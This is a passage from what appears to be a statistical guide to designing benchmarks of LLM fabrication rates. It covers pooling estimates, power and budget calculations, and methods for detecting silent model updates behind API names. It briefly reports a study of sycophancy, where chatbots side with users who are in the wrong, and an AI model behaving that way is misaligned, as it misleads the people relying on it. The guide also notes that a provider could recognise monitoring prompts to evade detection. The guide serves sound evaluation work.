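Across all countries, pooling reduces the typical error from 8.8 to 5.9 points, but it makes the estimates worse for countries whose true rates are unusual. If the true rate in this country were 45%, the pooled estimate would be about 14 points too low on average, and the 95% interval would miss the true rate about 41% of the time. This is a serious drawback for a benchmark meant to find countries that models serve badly. With 100 prompts, the weight would rise to 0.81, and an observed rate of 45% would give a pooled estimate of 40%.

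Pooling toward the average of similar countries, such as those in the same region, reduces the problem if the region explains part of what makes the country unusual. A researcher should publish the raw counts beside the pooled rates and collect more prompts for any country that looks extreme before drawing conclusions about it. For a country with no prompts, the formula returns the average, which is not evidence about that country.

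The same method works for the gap between two models, with gap variation replacing the variation between rates. With a gap variation of 10 points, a within-country variance of 0.17 and 20 prompts, the weight is 0.54. If the average gap is 5 points, an observed gap of 20 points in one country shrinks to about 13 points.

### Testing whether a gap differs between regions

Researchers often want to know whether model A's lead over model B is larger in one region than in another. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. A significant lead in one region and a non-significant lead in the other are not enough to show one. If the lead is 5 points in the first region and 3 in the second, each with a standard error of 2, only the first is significant. But the difference between the leads is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so there is little evidence that the regions differ.

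A researcher can extend the two-step method for countries to compare two regions. The researcher calculates the gap in each country, then uses a t-test to check whether the regions' average gaps differ.

If half of the prompts concern each of two regions, detecting an interaction (a difference between the two regional gaps) takes four times as many prompts as detecting an overall gap of the same size. Each regional gap has twice the variance of the overall gap, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again, so the standard error is twice as large. For rates near 20% and 25% with a correlation of 0.5, a five-point overall gap takes about 550 independent prompts to detect, a five-point interaction about 2,190, and a 2.5-point interaction about 8,760.

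The number of countries also limits precision. With 50 countries per region, 20 prompts per country and a gap variation of 10 points, the minimum detectable interaction is 7.6 points. Unlimited prompts about the same countries would lower it only to 5.6 points.

Hung tested whether the difference in fabrication between regions depended on the developer's home country. Fabrication was lower for questions about the Global South than for questions about the Global North, by 12.0 points in the two Chinese models and 10.0 points in the two Western ones. These gaps differ by 2.07 points before rounding (p = 0.076). The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.4. With that standard error, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the gaps only if the true difference was 3.3 points or more.

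Hung calls this marginal evidence, adds that it does not survive correction for multiple comparisons, and suggests that it may reflect particular models rather than where their developers are based. The results for each model support that explanation:

| Model | Developer | Correct answers, North | Correct answers, South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Western | 29.7% | 44.5% | 14.8 points |
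| Llama 4 Maverick | Western | 11.0% | 15.9% | 4.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Chinese | 25.1% | 37.2% | 12.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Chinese | 19.6% | 30.6% | 11.0 points |

The two Western models have the largest and the smallest differences, so their average is a poor guide to Western models in general. Treating the four differences as the data gives an interaction of 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about ±21 points. More countries or prompts would not help much, because testing a claim about developers' home countries requires more models from each group.

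The published rates differed more between North and South for the Chinese models, although Hung also interprets the estimate as showing that these models were more consistent between the two regions.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds ratios. Llama 4 Maverick gave so few correct answers that its difference in percentage points could hardly be large. With Llama, the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for the South as for the North, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 times with the other three models. Llama's difference is still the smallest on this scale, but it stands out less. Researchers should choose the scale in advance, and percentage points are usually easier to interpret.

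### Showing that two models are alike

A non-significant difference is not enough to show that two models are alike. For an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest gap between the models' fabrication rates that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.

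In the example with five models, A and B differ by 1.2 points with a standard error of 2, so the 90% interval runs from −2.1 to 4.5 points. The models are equivalent at a margin of 5 points but not at a margin of 2. On a very large benchmark, two models can be both significantly different and equivalent if the gap is real but too small to matter.

Showing that two models are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many prompts. If both models have a true rate of 20% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 prompts give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 3,430 give the same chance within 2 points. If the true gap is 1 point, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 10,000 prompts. Results for a single country usually can't establish equivalence. With 20 prompts, even an observed gap of zero has a 90% interval of about 15 points on either side.

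Neuhof and Benjamini also use a margin, but to keep tiny differences from affecting the ranking. They test whether one model's MMLU score exceeds another's by more than 2 points. With this margin, the models' ranges of ranks overlapped even when the analysis treated every answer as independent. Models with overlapping ranges are not necessarily equivalent, because failing to show that a gap exceeds 2 points does not show that it is smaller.

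The 90% interval for Hung's developer-origin estimate runs from about 0.2 to 4.0 points. If the published standard error is correct, this interval rules out an interaction of 5 points or more for these four models, but not one of 3 points.

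## Dividing a fixed budget between countries, prompts and repeats

A benchmark designer must divide a fixed budget among more countries, more prompts per country and repeated answers to the same prompt. The best split depends on how much each costs and how much error it removes. The example here is a benchmark of 20 models that should detect a gap of 5 percentage points with 80% power.

### Costs and variances for a 20-model benchmark

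| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap worth detecting | 5 points |
| Gap variation | 10 points |
| Within-country variance | 0.17 |
| Cost of adding a country | $20 |
| Cost of adding a prompt for all 20 models | $2 |
| Cost of a second answer to a prompt from all 20 models | $1 |

The cost of a country covers work a researcher does once per country, such as finding reliable statistics, arranging translation and recruiting people to label responses. Each prompt asks about a different fact, and costs $1 to verify the fact plus 5 cents for each model's answer. These prices are illustrative, and designers should replace them with their own. The split between countries and prompts depends on the ratio of the two costs, which is 10 here.

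That ratio changes with the number of models. If only two models answered, a prompt would cost $1.10 instead of $2, and the ratio would rise to 18.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, recommends reporting the number of questions, model calls, judge calls, human reviews and hours separately. A method that reduces one of these may increase another.

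### The cheapest number of prompts per country

With m prompts per country, each country costs $20 + $2m, and the budget determines how many countries the designer can afford. The variance of the average gap is (gap variation² + within-country variance/m) divided by the number of countries. For a given budget, the variance is therefore proportional to:

(gap variation² + within-country variance/m) × (country cost + prompt cost × m)

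Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only two of them depend on m. One is gap variation² × prompt cost × m, which grows with m. The other is within-country variance × country cost/m, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for m gives:

prompts per country = √(cost ratio × within-country variance / gap variation²)

In the example, this is √(10 × 0.17/0.01), or about 13. With two models and a cost ratio of 18, it would be about 18.

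*Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) derives the equivalent formula for medical and educational experiments whose treatment effect varies between sites. Yansaneh's *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, a chapter in a United Nations handbook, gives a version for surveys and notes that the best number of households per cluster does not depend on the total budget. Similarly, a designer with twice the money should test twice as many countries with the same 13 prompts each.

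The designer doesn't have to hit the optimum exactly. In a medical example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, the cheapest design takes four measurements per patient and costs 8,400 units, but three measurements cost only 8,640. The benchmark behaves similarly:

| Prompts per country | Countries for one comparison | Countries for all 190 pairs | Cost compared with the optimum |
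|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 139 | 355 | +24% |
| 13 | 73 | 187 | – |
| 20 | 59 | 150 | +5% |
| 40 | 45 | 115 | +34% |

Using 20 prompts per country instead of 13 adds only about 5% to the cost and reduces the number of countries by a fifth. This is worthwhile if data are hard to find for some countries.

A similar formula gives the best number of answers per prompt:

answers per prompt = √((cost of a fact / cost of one round of answers) × (variance from random answers / variance between facts))

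In the example, verifying a fact and collecting one round of answers cost $1 each. If random variation between repeated answers to the same prompt accounts for a fifth of the within-country variance, the formula gives 0.5 answers per prompt, so one is enough. If it accounts for half and verifying a fact costs four times as much as a round of answers, the formula gives two. Repeats are most useful when facts are expensive to verify and a model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot.

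### How many countries the comparisons require

The number of countries is:

countries = (threshold + 0.84)² × (gap variation² + within-country variance/m) / gap²

For one planned comparison, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0231/0.0025, which rounds up to 73 countries. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 3.01 for 19 comparisons with a reference model and to 3.65 for all 190 pairs.

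| Planned comparisons | Countries | Prompts | Responses from 20 models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73 | 949 | 18,980 | $3,358 |
| 19 with a reference model | 137 | 1,781 | 35,620 | $6,302 |
| All 190 pairs | 187 | 2,431 | 48,620 | $8,602 |

Testing all pairs instead of one pair requires about 2.6 times the budget. Using the t-distribution would add about two countries to the first design, five to the second and seven to the third.

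The 80% power applies to each pair separately. If ten models really differ from the reference model by 5 points, the second design will detect eight of those differences on average and usually miss at least one.

Gap variation has a large effect on these numbers. The next table recalculates the best number of prompts per country for each value.

| Gap variation | Prompts per country | Countries, one comparison | Countries, 19 comparisons | Countries, 190 pairs | Total prompts, 190 pairs |
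|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 26 | 29 | 54 | 73 | 1,898 |
| 10 points | 13 | 73 | 137 | 187 | 2,431 |
| 15 points | 9 | 130 | 246 | 334 | 3,006 |

At 15 points, two of the three designs require more countries than the roughly 195 that exist.

### What to do when there are too few countries

Even 187 countries is unrealistic for many benchmarks, since most of Hung's indicators cover 80 or fewer. With a gap variation of 10 points, 80 countries would be too few to give 80% power to detect a five-point gap in all 190 pairs, because that takes at least 81 countries however many prompts are used. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, describe the same kind of limit for medical trials, where a trial with too few clusters cannot reach the desired power however many people each cluster contains.

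One solution is to test fewer claims. Comparing 19 models with a reference can be done with 80 countries and 49 prompts per country, and a single comparison takes only 73 countries and 13 prompts per country.

The researcher can also accept a larger minimum detectable difference. With 80 countries and 13 prompts each, the minimum is 4.8 points for one comparison, 6.5 points for 19 comparisons and 7.6 points for all pairs. A 7.6-point limit is acceptable for many purposes, provided the researcher reports it.

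Extra prompts per country can reduce the number of countries needed. With a gap variation of 15 points, comparing 19 models with a reference takes 246 countries at nine prompts each, or 195 countries at 17 prompts each. Testing all pairs of models in 195 countries would take 102 prompts per country, or 19,890 in total.

The last option is to narrow the conclusion. For a claim about the average gap across today's 195 countries, the finite population correction reduces the requirement for all pairs from 187 countries to 132, still with 13 prompts each. If the claim concerns only the countries tested, variation between countries no longer adds to the error, and about 1,370 prompts spread evenly over those countries are enough for all pairs.

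### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

A designer can estimate the two variances by running a small pilot of the benchmark, for example with 20 countries and 20 prompts each. The countries should be a random sample of those the full benchmark might include. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters when estimating variances from part of a dataset, because a scattered selection of questions loses information about how results within a cluster vary together. The pilot also has to collect at least two answers to some prompts to separate the randomness of answers from the differences between facts.

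A pilot of this size usually estimates the within-country variance to within about a fifth of its true value. Its estimate of how much the gap between two models varies across countries is much less certain, because the pilot has only 20 countries. If that estimate is 10 points for one pair of models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 points. A single comparison with 13 prompts per country could then need anywhere from 48 to 139 countries. With 40 countries in the pilot, the interval would run from 6 to 15 points.

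In a pilot with only ten countries and ten prompts per country, the estimated gap variation is zero nearly a quarter of the time, even if the true value is 10 points. A designer who believed that estimate would choose far too few countries.

Running all 20 models in the pilot helps because it gives 190 estimates of the gap variation, one for each pair, instead of a single estimate. If every pair had the same gap variation and the models' strengths in particular countries were unrelated, 20 countries would narrow the interval to about 9 to 11 points. But Kotawala's results showed that pairs differ, so it is safer to plan for a pair with high variation than for the average pair.

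Copas and Hooper recommend choosing a design that has enough power across the whole plausible range of inputs. The "maximin" approach in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* does this by planning for the largest plausible variances. For one comparison in the 20-model benchmark, planning for a gap variation of 15 points costs $4,940, compared with $3,358 for 10 points. The first design has 92% power if the true value is 10 points, but the second has only 62% power if the true value is 15. The extra cost is probably worthwhile when the comparison matters and collecting more data later would be difficult.

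### Checking the design by simulation

The formulas assume bell curves, equal numbers of prompts and a simple test. A simulation can check the design with the analysis that the researcher actually plans to use:

1. Choose an average fabrication rate for each model, including some pairs with equal rates and some that differ by 5 points.
2. Draw each model's rate in each country so that the gaps between models have the chosen variation.
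3. For every fact, generate a fabrication or another response from each model. Make the models' results correlated, so that some facts are hard for all of them.
4. Add the expected problems, such as missing facts, refusals and errors by the judge.
5. Run the planned test on the simulated data, including the correction for multiple comparisons.
6. Record which five-point gaps the test detects and whether it finds a difference between any equal models.
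7. Repeat the process from step 2 about 10,000 times. The share of runs that detect a given gap is the power, and the share with at least one false positive is the family-wise error rate.
8. Repeat everything with higher and lower values for the uncertain inputs.

With 10,000 simulation runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 0.8 points. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* includes a short program for the simplest case, in which two models with accuracies of 85% and 87% are tested on separate sets of questions. The formula gives 4,724 questions per model for 80% power, and 40,000 simulated comparisons of that size gave a power of 80.2%.

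Simulation also exposes impossible inputs. If two models fabricate 2% and 3% of the time, the gap between them can hardly vary by 10 points across countries, because many countries would need negative rates. A designer with pilot data can avoid such inputs by resampling whole countries from it, although a pilot with few countries will not show the full range of variation.

### Selecting informative prompts

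Many benchmark questions add little information because nearly every model gets them right, or because other questions already distinguish the same models. Researchers have tried to estimate a model's full score from a small, carefully chosen subset. Ling and colleagues report that on several popular benchmarks, less than 20% of the questions can closely reproduce the full set's results. They conclude that no reduction is safe for every benchmark.

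In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) use results from models that have already answered every question. They pick questions that predict the total score but overlap little with each other, then fit a regression to predict a new model's total from its answers to those questions. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, the predictions were more accurate than those of existing methods, but they tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. The researchers warn against using such subsets for models that are much better or worse than the earlier ones, as new models often are.

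Adaptive methods choose questions while the test is running. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that reduces the number of questions by up to 90%. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses more questions to compare models with similar scores and stops early when models are clearly separated. With its stopping rule, testing took 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than adaptive tests of fixed length. The savings are smaller when models are close, and Ling and colleagues note that ranking such models may take almost the full benchmark.

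A new fabrication benchmark often lacks the data these methods require. Adaptive selection usually needs questions whose difficulty is already known. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes a "cold start" problem for methods that rely on earlier results, because they need a diverse set of models that have already taken the test.

Small subsets are also unreliable for comparing similar models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked how often subsets ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. Ten randomly selected MMLU questions gave the same order at least 80% of the time only for models about 20 points apart. The gap needed fell to 12.5 points with tinyBenchmarks, a popular selection method, and to about 3 with the best method. With around 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the other methods.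 Among 32 models of similar size tested on MMLU-Pro, 51% of pairs were within 5 points, too close for subsets of 25 questions to order reliably.

Ranking two models correctly takes far fewer prompts than showing a significant difference between them. With a random subset of prompts, the ranking is right 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, but a significance test has 80% power only if the gap is 2.80 standard errors. Detecting the same gap with a significance test therefore takes about 11 times as many prompts. With 250 random prompts and a variance of 0.17, the minimum detectable difference is about 7 percentage points, before allowing for variation between countries.

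Choosing prompts for their predictive value also complicates significance tests, because the usual standard error assumes a random sample. A selected subset may leave out whole countries or overrepresent prompts that distinguish between models. A full-benchmark score predicted from the subset also includes the full benchmark's error, so it cannot be a better guide to new facts than the full benchmark. If the researcher instead draws prompts at random with known but unequal probabilities, weighting each result by 1 divided by the prompt's selection probability corrects the average, but very uneven weights make the estimate less precise.

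Selected prompts are most useful for quick checks during development or for deciding which models to test further. For published comparisons between close models, a random sample of countries and facts is a better use of the budget.

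## Detecting a model that changes under the same name

The calculations so far assume that each model stays the same from the first prompt to the last. Most researchers use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a company's servers. The company can change the model, or how it runs, without changing the name researchers put in their requests. A difference between this year's fabrication rate and last year's may therefore come from an update that nobody outside the company knows about.

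### What can change behind a name

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can move from one snapshot to another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of `deepseek-chat`, a name available since May 2024 that DeepSeek has moved through several versions. Anthropic's aliases also "update over time", and Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable Gemini model.

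A fixed snapshot can also behave differently if the provider changes something around it:

| What changes | Possible effect on the fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Hosting company | Hosts run the same model with different software, hardware and settings |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the model's internal numbers to save money can alter its answers |
| System prompt (standing instructions added before the user's prompt) | An instruction to admit uncertainty turns some fabrications into refusals |
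| Search access | The model looks up a statistic instead of recalling it |
| Default reasoning effort | The model does more or less work before it answers |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks some answers, which then count as refusals |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind the name. After product drift, the old score belongs to a different model. The response does not reveal either kind of drift.

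### How Hung reached the four models

Hung chose models with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that other researchers could test exactly the same versions. However, the scores came from copies that companies hosted:

| Model | Host | Name or version used |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | The alias `mistral-large-latest`, which led to a version labelled 2512 |
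| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Together AI | An undated name, `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3` |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Together AI | A reduced-precision (FP8) version, with some prompts sent to another endpoint |
| Llama 4 Maverick | OpenRouter | A few early prompts went to a reduced-precision version at Together AI |

An endpoint is the address of one model at one host. FP8 stores each of a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the more usual 16. Anyone who repeats the study through `mistral-large-latest` may now reach a different model. OpenRouter passes requests to other companies, so the host for Llama could have varied even after Hung stopped using Together AI directly.

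Hung's statement that both Qwen endpoints served the same weights is doubtful, because the second was labelled "Instruct-2507", which looks like a date in July 2025, and Hung describes the model under test as an April 2025 release. Hung stored information about the source of each response, so a simple check would be to compare the two endpoints' fabrication rates on similar facts. Without that check, the published rates describe a particular mixture of hosted versions. To reproduce the rates more exactly, researchers would have to download the weights and run them at the same precision.

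### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Agreement rates in Hung's repeat test ranged from 83.8% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Mistral. A researcher who reran the prompts a month later should therefore expect about 5% to 16% of a model's answers to differ, even if the model had not changed.

When two tokens are nearly tied, a model may pick either one, because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the result depends a little on how they group the steps. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) that traces much of this variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes with demand, which changes how the steps are grouped. Horace He and colleagues propose software whose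 results do not depend on batch size, but only whoever hosts the model can install it.

Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks in 2025. The probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average. A lasting shift in that average would suggest a change in the model or in how the host runs it.

Models are also inconsistent on other tests. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score was 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. One wrong answer to a question that a model used to get right is therefore very weak evidence that the model was updated.

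### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

The most direct way to detect a change is to ask the same questions on a schedule:

1. The researcher chooses a fixed set of prompts and keeps the settings and the judge unchanged.
2. In the first week, the researcher runs the set several times, at different hours and on different days. This measures how often verdicts change by chance, including any effect of demand on the servers.
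3. At each later check, the researcher compares every verdict with the baseline and applies McNemar's test.
4. If the difference is significant, the researcher reruns the set at once. If the result holds, the full benchmark needs a new run.

Suppose a model's verdicts change by chance on 6% of prompts between two runs, half in each direction, and an update makes the model fabricate on a further 5%. The verdicts then differ on about 11% of prompts, so V is 0.11 − 0.05², or 0.1075, and the paired formula gives about 340 prompts for 80% power to detect the update. If every mismatch in Hung's repeated answers had changed the verdict, the same calculation would give about 310 prompts for Mistral Large 3 and 660 for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

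More frequent checks produce more false alarms. The table shows how many to expect per year at the 5% threshold, and the Bonferroni correction needed to keep the chance of any false alarm that year at or below 5%.

| Checks per year | False alarms per year without correction | Corrected threshold | Prompts per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 340 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.0042 | 590 |
| 52 | 2.6 | 0.00096 | 740 |
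| 365 | 18 | 0.00014 | 930 |

At 5 cents per answer, the price in the earlier budget example, weekly checks of one model would cost about $1,900 a year and daily checks about $17,000. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

An update can also leave the fabrication rate unchanged by fixing some answers and spoiling as many others. McNemar's test cannot detect this, so *RADE* (2026) recommends checking each update of a system by the share of prompts whose verdict changed. If earlier runs show that 6% of verdicts change by chance, a single check needs about 150 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. This measure misses changes that leave the verdict the same, such as one wrong number replacing another, so a benchmark of statistics should compare the numbers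 as well as the verdicts.

*RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh prompts. A provider might train a later model on a prompt set that has long been in use, and the model's score would then improve on those prompts but not on others.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Scoring answers as right or wrong discards most of the information in them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares the text itself, with no judge or answer key. The researcher needs reference answers, either generated from the published weights of an open model or collected from the same API at an earlier date.

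1. The researcher collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the reference and the API, at temperature 1.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. It compares the average match between answers from the same source with the average match between answers from different sources. If the sources are identical, the two averages should be about equal.
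4. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by reducing their precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's origin. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It always detected a swap between models from different families, and it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models about 75% of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

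Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published. At their 1% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average. Some hosted versions were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1.

A difference in the text does not always mean a difference in accuracy. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. A significant result is therefore a reason to rerun a fabrication benchmark, but it does not show whether the fabrication rate has changed.

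*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that takes only one answer per prompt from the API. The researcher generates about 100 answers with a local copy of the model and checks where the API's answer ranks among them by probability. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. This method needs a local copy, so it suits open-weight models such as Hung's but not proprietary ones.

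### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues use these to monitor a model with a one-letter prompt and a one-token answer. They send the prompt ten times on each of two occasions, average each token's log probability for each occasion, and take the average absolute difference between the two. They then shuffle the responses between occasions to get a p-value, as Gao and colleagues do in their test.

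The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions of five small models, many with only tiny changes. Detection accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 50%. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Detection accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
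| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 87.8% | $332 |
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | 67.0% | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the clear advantage of token probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. The token-probability method can detect a single step of further training, which may have no measurable effect on a model's fabrication rate.

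The method's main limitation is that it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. It also cannot distinguish a new model from a change in hardware, and it can miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer. A one-letter prompt would probably not reveal a new safety filter for political questions. A provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and keep its response constant, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if anyone noticed would outweigh the benefit.

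In a later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for token probabilities. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so the model alternates between them even at temperature zero. They find these prompts by sending many random ones three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. For most commercial endpoints, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. They then record how often each answer appears and check later whether the proportions have changed.

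These prompts are very sensitive because a tiny change to the model can break a tie. At temperature zero, the same change would not alter the answer to a prompt with one clear favourite, so ordinary benchmark prompts are poor at detecting small updates. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones that use only the text of the answers.

The cheapest workable arrangement is probably to run one of these sensitive tests daily and the fixed set of factual prompts monthly, with an extra run of the factual prompts after each alarm. The sensitive test shows when the model changed, and the factual prompts show whether the change affected fabrication. Tests based on near-ties or token probabilities will miss some changes, so the monthly run should go ahead even without an alarm.

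### How often models have changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to the problem in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in mathematics, computer code and answers to sensitive questions. They also measured how often one version disagreed with itself, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives as 2.8% and 7.0%. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) object that the March and June models were explicitly different versions. The 2023 study is good evidence that an update can change behaviour a lot, but not that a fixed snapshot changes unannounced.

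*A Calibrated Instrument* cites a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. The name was an alias, so OpenAI could have moved it to a new version in that time.

The broadest evidence comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked token probabilities hourly at 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and all but three affected open-weight models. Their sample included two models from Hung's study, though at other hosts. DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Fireworks AI had three suspected changes between June and December 2025, and Llama 4 Maverick at Lambda had one between June and September.

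Chauvin and colleagues contacted providers, but none confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to share details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. The threshold was strict (12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation), so false alarms are unlikely to explain many of the 37 detected changes. Some may have been hardware or software changes that had little effect on the answers.

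If changes occur independently at this average rate, the chance that at least one of 20 hosted models changes during a one-month benchmark is about 76%. But the rate varies between providers. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is compatible with a true rate from zero to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

A dated snapshot is safer than an alias, but it may also change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` evaluated another AI system's work. In May 2026, its evaluations strongly affected that system's preferences, with an average effect of 1.18 on the study's scale over eight runs. In June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers conclude that a silent update is the only plausible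 explanation. Chance can't explain the difference, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce exact zeros. Rerunning the May prompts on another host of the same snapshot would have helped distinguish a silent update from a software fault.

Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a bug doubled a fabrication rate of 20% on the affected requests, the overall rate would rise by only 3.2 points, and detecting that rise in a single check would take about 700 prompts instead of 340.

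Chatbots' answers can also change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports the first results. Staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They found many reliable answers, some outdated information and a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A changed answer could come from chance, a new search result or a model update. To rule out chance, a researcher would have to ask each question several times a day.

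### The API and the consumer app

A model can also behave differently on the same day depending on how people access it. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT often add system prompts, memory, safety measures and automatic routing between models. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their APIs and their apps, collecting 57,000 responses. They measured sycophancy, such as validating or siding with users who were in the wrong.

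Sycophancy was generally higher in the apps, with odds up to 7.6 times as high as through the API. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, which counted how often a model told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API, so no single correction could convert API scores into app scores for every model.

Klem and Peters did not measure fabrication, so the difference between the API and the app could be larger or smaller for factual questions. An app that searches the web would probably give fewer wrong statistics than the same model without search. Until someone also tests the app, a fabrication rate from an API is best read as applying only to developers who use the model that way.

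### What providers offer

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek:

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that users can select | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
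| Lets outsiders verify that it serves the model it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Researchers can therefore usually avoid an alias, but they have to trust the company not to change the snapshot. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage independent tests, so researchers should read the terms before setting up regular monitoring.

Providers eventually retire snapshots. Requests to a retired snapshot may fail or, as *Auditing a Moving Target* notes, the provider may redirect them to another model. A redirect is worse for a benchmark because the software keeps working and stores the new model's answers under the old name. A researcher should check the provider's retirement dates before starting a long study, and test the replacement while the old snapshot is still available to link the two sets of scores.

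### What to record with every score

A later reader can judge whether two scores concern the same system only if the researcher has recorded how each was produced. For each model, the record should include:

- the exact name in the request, the name that the API returned, and the snapshot behind any alias
- the host, the endpoint and the numerical precision, if the host discloses it
- whether the answers came from an API or an app
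- the dates and times of the first and last responses
- the system prompt, temperature, output limit and reasoning effort, including any defaults
- whether the model had access to search or other tools
- how often repeated answers and repeated verdicts agreed, and how far apart in time the repeats were
- the results of any monitoring, with the smallest change it could detect
- the full text of every prompt and response, with the endpoint that produced it

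The raw responses are the most valuable item on the list, because researchers can rescore them after the model is no longer available. If a provider changes a model during a study, researchers can also use the dates and endpoints to separate answers given before the change from those given after it.

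## Linking scores across replaced models, prompts and judges

Researchers who know what changed between two scores can work out whether the scores are still comparable:

| What changed | How to compare the scores | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Directly, prompt by prompt | None |
| The judge | Score the stored responses again with the new judge | None, if all the responses survive |
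| The prompts or facts | Link the two versions through prompts or models they share | Link error |

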